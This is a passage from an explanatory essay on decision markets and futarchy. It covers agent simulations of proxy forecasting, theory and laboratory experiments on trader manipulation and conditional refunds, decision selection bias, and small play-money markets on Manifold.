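Wang and Pfeiffer tested both weighted decision markets and proxy forecasting on programs that learn from their payments. Both sets of simulations use a contextual bandit problem, a repeated choice in which each round begins with clues about the actions and reveals only the result of the action taken. Several agents have different clues, and each acts to maximise its own payments.

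In Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, the decision maker has no information of its own. The agents report probabilities for each action's results, and a strictly proper decision scoring rule determines their payments. These payments allow the agents to learn to solve the bandit problem together.

The 2023 simulations added a signal for the decision maker and used it to score the forecasts. They had two actions and three agents. Each agent saw the previous agent's report, combined it with its own signal and passed on a new report. The agents started with random settings and adjusted them to increase their payments, while the decision maker learned to choose an action based on the final report and its own signal.

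After about 5 million rounds, the difference between the final report and the ideal forecast had levelled off. The decision maker then succeeded about as often as a statistical model given every signal and its reliability. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that proxy forecasting can lead to fully informed decisions without randomisation, though they haven't tested it on people or on more complicated choices.

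The simulated decision maker did randomise, however, because it started without knowing what the reports implied about the actions and had to learn by trying both. Proxy forecasting removes the need to randomise to keep traders honest, but a decision maker who doesn't yet know how the signals relate to success still has to explore.

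## Manipulation and selection effects in human decision markets

The theorems about decision markets mostly assume traders who care only about their trading profits. Traders may also want a particular decision, and under futarchy they could gain a great deal from that decision. Futarchy is Hanson's proposed form of government, in which voters decide what to aim for and speculators work out how to achieve it. Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, a decision market estimates this measure with and without the policy, and the government adopts the policy if the estimate is higher with it.

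### What a manipulator pays, and to whom

A trader who benefits from a decision will pay more for shares than they are worth. The forum post *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* considers how much more. If she has to buy n shares with an expected value of v each, and the decision is worth b to her, she can pay up to v + b/n per share. Suppose shares in option A are worth 70 cents and shares in option B are worth 50 cents. If she has to buy 10,000 shares in B and would gain $3,000 if B were chosen, she can pay up to 80 cents per share, which is enough to put B ahead.

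Other traders could profit by selling B at that price. According to the post, though, they might have to borrow shares first, and the manipulator could refuse to lend hers. They don't need to borrow if anyone can pay the organiser $1 for a set of one share in every outcome, because they can sell the overpriced share from the set. Then only their own budgets limit how much they can sell.

Hanson argues that manipulation can be useful because it rewards the traders who bet against it. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to a standard model of trading a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders are unsure what the target is. Its average value doesn't affect prices, because they expect a push in that direction and correct for it. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts like the orders of noise traders,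 who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Informed traders can then make more profit, so more people pay to become informed, and prices can become more accurate on average. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* concludes that big-money manipulators would be good for markets on climate change.

The simplest model of this type, due to the economist Albert Kyle, shows how large the effect can be. N traders know the asset's true value, and a market maker sees only the total of all orders. Each informed trader expects to earn

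σ_v × σ_u / ((N + 1) × √N),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u is that of the uninformed orders. The price leaves a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the variance in value unexplained. Let σ_v be 10 cents and σ_u be 100 shares, and suppose it costs $4 to find out the value. A single informed trader earns $5, but two would earn only $2.36 each, so one person does the research and half the variance remains. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise σ_u to 500 shares, four informed traders can earn $5 each. The unexplained variance falls to a fifth, and the manipulator bears most of the cost.

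This argument holds only if the informed traders' bets settle. In a conditional market, a manipulator who wants B can instead push the price of A below 50 cents. If the decision maker then takes B, the manipulator gets her money back and the informed traders who bought A earn nothing. The rich trader that keeps a logical inductor's agent taking the 5 gets its money back in the same way.

Underpricing A is still risky for the manipulator. If other traders buy enough of A to keep its price highest, the decision maker takes A and the manipulator has to pay them. As in a logical inductor, the result depends on who can stake more, but human traders who notice the underpricing can borrow or bring in partners.

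Buyers may hesitate even when they have the money, because a bet that is later refunded ties up their capital without earning a return. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulates this effect in ordinary markets. When stakes earned no interest, agents put 16.9% of their wealth into markets that settled far in the future and 74.9% into markets that settled soon. The manipulator's capital is tied up too, but she gets the decision she wants in return.

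Occasional random decisions don't remove a manipulator's advantage unless the organiser also increases the payments. Suppose a contractor must sell a million underpriced bets on a rival to win a contract, and would lose 20 cents on each if they settled. Her expected loss is $200,000 if the bets always settle, but only $2,000 if the decision maker hires the rival at random 1% of the time and pays the ordinary amounts. The weighted payments described earlier would bring her expected loss back to $200,000.

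### Traders whose motives others know

Other traders may still learn from a manipulator if they know what she wants. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies this in an ordinary prediction market, where every bet settles. In their example, a health agency runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and buys more vaccine if the final probability is high. A vaccine maker with private information trades first, and another trader follows.

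To simplify, suppose the vaccine maker's information puts the chance of widespread flu at either 0.4 or 0.6, and the other trader has no information of his own. Their trading profits follow a logarithmic scoring rule, with natural logarithms and payments in dollars. The maker also earns $1 times the final probability from vaccine sales. If the other trader believed every report, a maker with the low estimate could report 0.6. It would lose 8 cents on average in the market but gain 20 cents in sales, so the other trader can't trust a report of 0.6.

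A maker with the high estimate can solve this by exaggerating. Reporting 0.71 costs it about 3 cents, but would cost a maker with the low estimate about 21 cents, which is more than the extra sales are worth. The other trader can therefore infer that the true estimate is 0.6 and move the price back to it. A maker with the low estimate reports 0.4, so the final price is right in both cases. Chen and colleagues compare this to economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which productive workers acquire education that would not be worthwhile for less productive ones.

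In other equilibria, the vaccine maker reports the same number whatever it knows, so the market loses the maker's information. For some combinations of beliefs and outside payoffs, no equilibrium reveals all the information. The same is true if the other trader is unsure whether the outside incentive exists and the incentive would be large enough. In the example, a trader with the high estimate and no vaccine to sell would report 0.6, and a vaccine maker with the low estimate would copy that report.

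The exaggerated report is convincing because it costs the trader money. A conditional market refunds that money when the decision maker rejects the option, so a trader who wants B chosen can't prove her honesty by naming a very low price for A.

### Experiments with people

Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which settled their bets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that these platforms also limited each trader's exposure to a few thousand dollars, so their record provides little evidence about a trader with most of the money.

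Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel tested the effect of refunds directly in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017). They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded nearly half of them for failing a test on the rules. The remaining traders knew the exact contents of two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A program acted as the decision maker. Its goal was to draw a black ball, but its only information was the market prices.

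Suppose urn A has 68 black balls and opens at 50 cents, while urn B has 32 and opens at 70. B's price is further from the truth, so a trader gains more if the program draws from B. Under the logarithmic market rule used in the experiment, correcting B and pushing A below it yields about 4.6 times the expected profit of correcting both prices. In the situations that rewarded manipulation, manipulating paid about five times as much on average as trading honestly.

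In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds each under one of four decision rules. When manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error of the two markets was about 33 percentage points if the program drew from both urns regardless of the prices. The error was almost 6 points higher if the program always drew from the urn with the higher price, or if it was just more likely to draw from that urn. There was no such increase when manipulation was unprofitable.

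The effect on decisions was small. Across all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 17.4% of the time when the program drew from both urns and 21.8% when it followed the prices. The partly random rule did much worse, selecting the worse urn 40.2% of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomising does more harm than good. But they don't describe increasing payments for unlikely decisions, so the experiment doesn't test the randomised scheme that makes honesty optimal in theory.

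In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Prices were no less accurate when the program followed them than when it picked an urn at random. The estimated effect on pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so an increase of up to about 9 points is compatible with the results. That range includes the effect Teschner and colleagues found with one trader, so their conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation is too firm.

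A second trader makes manipulation riskier, because they may restore A's price before the close, but the last person to trade doesn't face that risk. The American Civics Exchange awarded cash prizes based on its prices at a monthly deadline, and a note in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes how traders manipulated those prices just before the deadline. The exchange responded by closing at a random, unannounced time.

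Traders in the urn experiments had no stake in the decision itself. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, gave some traders a stake and studied how managers responded. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders, four managers and 14 markets, for 196 markets in total.

In each market, one of three states was true. Half of the traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other half learned this about the second false state, so together they could identify the true one. They traded a security for each state, and the security for the true state paid 10 units of experimental money. The managers saw the transaction prices and voted for one of three policies or the status quo. The policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, a wrong policy cost 400, and the status quo paid 100.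 In about half of the markets, two of the traders were manipulators who would gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

In seven sessions, everyone knew whether a market contained manipulators. In the other seven, the two potential manipulators knew, and everyone else knew only that the chance was 50%.

| Market | Highest price was for the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Average payoff from trusting the prices | Average payoff from actual votes |
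|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 89.3% | 343 | 312 |
| No manipulators, but others were unsure | 95.2% | 75.6% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 58.9% | 180–230 | Below 100 |
| Manipulators, but others were unsure | 68% | 58.0% | 130–175 | Below 100 |

(The ranges cover managers who always follow the highest price and those who do so only when it is well above the next.)

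In the second row of the table, the prices were as informative as in the first, but suspicion alone led the managers to give up 37% of what they could have earned by following them. When manipulators were present, the managers would have done better on average by ignoring the market than by voting as they did. They often voted against the highest price even when it was reliable. In markets with known manipulators, the highest price identified the true state in 14 of the 15 cases where it was at least four times the next highest.

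Manipulation was profitable in this experiment even though every bet settled. The manipulators earned an average of 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when others were unsure. They would have earned about 250 by doing nothing if the managers had chosen the right policy. When bets settle, a manipulator loses money to the people who trade against her, but she can accept that loss if the decision is worth enough to her. These losses also couldn't leave the manipulators with less to trade in later markets, because Choo and colleagues gave every trader the same new stock of money and securities each time.

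Earlier laboratory studies reached conflicting results. According to Chen and colleagues, Hanson and two co-authors paid half their traders extra for higher prices in a 2006 experiment and found no loss of accuracy. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter challenged the view that these markets resist manipulation. Choo and colleagues report that manipulators in that experiment made prices completely uninformative, and that inexperienced observers' forecasts tended to be the opposite of the truth.

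These experiments measure how often people notice and take chances to manipulate. That frequency has little bearing on a logical inductor, where a trader that underprices the 10 is always present and only its share of the wealth matters. An experiment could test the relevant mechanism by letting traders carry their winnings from one decision to the next and refunding bets on rejected options. The manipulators should then keep their share of the wealth for as long as they prevent the better option from being chosen.

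### Two coins and a market without a manipulator

A conditional price can also mislead when nobody wants to influence the decision. The blogger Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin.

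Coin A is slightly more likely than coin B to land heads, but a trader may pay more for a bet that B will land heads. If other people find out that B always lands tails, they will sell that bet, the organiser will flip A, and the trader will get a refund. If they find out that B always lands heads, the trader will win.

Let q be the chance that others discover the truth about B before the close, and suppose the organiser flips B if nobody does. The bet on B settles unless others discover that it always lands tails, so it settles with probability 1 − 0.41q. It wins with probability 0.59. The fair price is therefore

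0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

| Chance that others discover the truth about B | Fair price of a bet on B |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.59 |
| 0.04 | $0.60 |
| 0.1 | $0.62 |
| 0.5 | $0.74 |
| 1 | $1.00 |

A 5% chance of discovery is enough to raise B's price above A's. If nobody discovers the truth, the organiser flips B, the worse coin, though this reduces the chance of heads by only one percentage point. The loss can be larger. If q is one half, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of always landing heads would have a higher price than A.

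Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up such a market. In his version, the organiser revealed the truth about B 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price quickly rose to about 90%. Traders therefore responded to the refund much as Dynomight had predicted. But the early price did not harm the decision, because by the close everyone knew which coin was better.

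Critics replied that the reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid would put B ahead. Suppose A is at 60 cents and B at 59, and the market is about to close. A trader who knows nothing new about B and pushes it to 61 cents causes the organiser to flip coin B. She can't treat B's lead as evidence that someone else has examined the coin, because she created the lead herself. She has paid 61 cents for a bet worth 59 and should sell. If all traders know the same facts and understand the rule, nobody should push B into the lead.

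This reply works best when a trader knows that no one will act after her. Dynomight accepts that the final bidder has a reason to be honest, but designed a second case in which nobody can know who that will be. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes without warning and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about B. The two events are equally likely to come first, so q is one half and B should trade at about 74 cents until one of them happens. Half the time, the market closes first and the organiser flips the worse coin.

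In this case, even a trader who puts B ahead can expect to profit if she pays less than 74 cents, because the truth may still come out before the bet settles.

### Hanson's remedy and the remaining dispute

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. He calls this decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999.

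The bias can reverse the market's advice. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive, and there are two equally likely pairs of share values, each giving the value if the board dismisses the chief executive and the value if it doesn't. The board will know which pair is correct when it decides.

| | Value if dismissed | Value if kept | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
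| First pair | $80 | $60 | Dismiss |
| Second pair | $95 | $100 | Keep |
| Average | $87.50 | $80 | |

Someone without the board's information should prefer dismissal, which is worth $7.50 more on average. But traders know that the board will dismiss the chief executive only if the first pair is correct, so they price the shares at $80 conditional on dismissal and $100 otherwise. An outsider who followed these prices would make the worse choice. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* uses a similar example and argues that such reversals are rare across the cases he considers.

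Hanson's main remedy is to ensure that the decision uses no information that the prices lack. People with the decision maker's information should be free to trade, and the organiser should announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If the right time is uncertain, as in Dynomight's second case, he would hold a separate market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as an option alongside A and B. Traders would then know that no news could arrive between their trades and the decision.

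Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the policies that a government would otherwise adopt, so that prices conditional on rejection are less biased. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. That depends on how likely traders think adoption is. If they expect the government to favour a policy half the time, random rejections make up less than 5% of all rejections, and the price still mainly reflects the ordinary ones. If they are 99% sure the government will favour it, more than four fifths of rejections are random, and the price is much more useful.

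Other critics of futarchy argue that even a market that makes the decision itself can create selection effects, because traders have different information. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share in good times and $60 in bad times, and a lavish headquarters would cost $5 a share. If traders expect the market to approve the building only in good times, the fair prices are $95 with the building and $60 without it. The price is higher with the building because approval is evidence of good times, even though the building itself makes the company less valuable.

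A trader who knows that times are good and has enough money could correct this by raising the no-building price above $95. The company would then reject the building, and her shares would be worth $100. A trader with little money can't change the decision, so her bet would be refunded. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when information is spread among many small traders. A market with a few large traders can better correct such a price, but is also easier for one of them to manipulate.

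The dispute is now mostly about how often these conditions occur and how hard it would be to avoid them. Dynomight sees conditional prices as evidence of correlation that a decision maker should use as cautiously as any other observational data. The Manifold article compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem that careful design can limit. It also notes that the coin example relies on unusually exact odds and a predictable moment when the truth comes out.

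An agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices largely avoids Hanson's sequence, because it acts as soon as it has computed the day's prices. But the manipulator can misprice the 10 without any late news.

### Small decision markets in practice

Manifold users also let a market choose their moves in a match of rock paper scissors. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, fixed each move in advance. The market then offered a conditional bet on each of Manifold's three possible moves. At a set time, Manifold played the move with the highest price, and bets on the other two became void. Bets on the moves Manifold played settled according to whether it won the whole match.

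Tumbles knew the right reply and could bet at the start of each round, though not in the last 12 hours. The other traders faced someone who had private information and possibly a reason to mislead them. Manifold won 4–3. If both players had picked their moves at random, each would have had a 50% chance of winning the match, so the result is very weak evidence that the market chose well.

*0.202 bits of evidence in favor of futarchy* describes markets on the results of self-experiments. Two donors contributed 500 and 1,000 units of Manifold's play money to subsidise trading, and the site added 450 units to each market. The 0.202 bits correspond to odds of about 1.15 to 1 in favour of futarchy, and another calculation in the post gives about 1.8 to 1. Even the higher odds would raise an undecided reader's probability from 50% to only about 64%.
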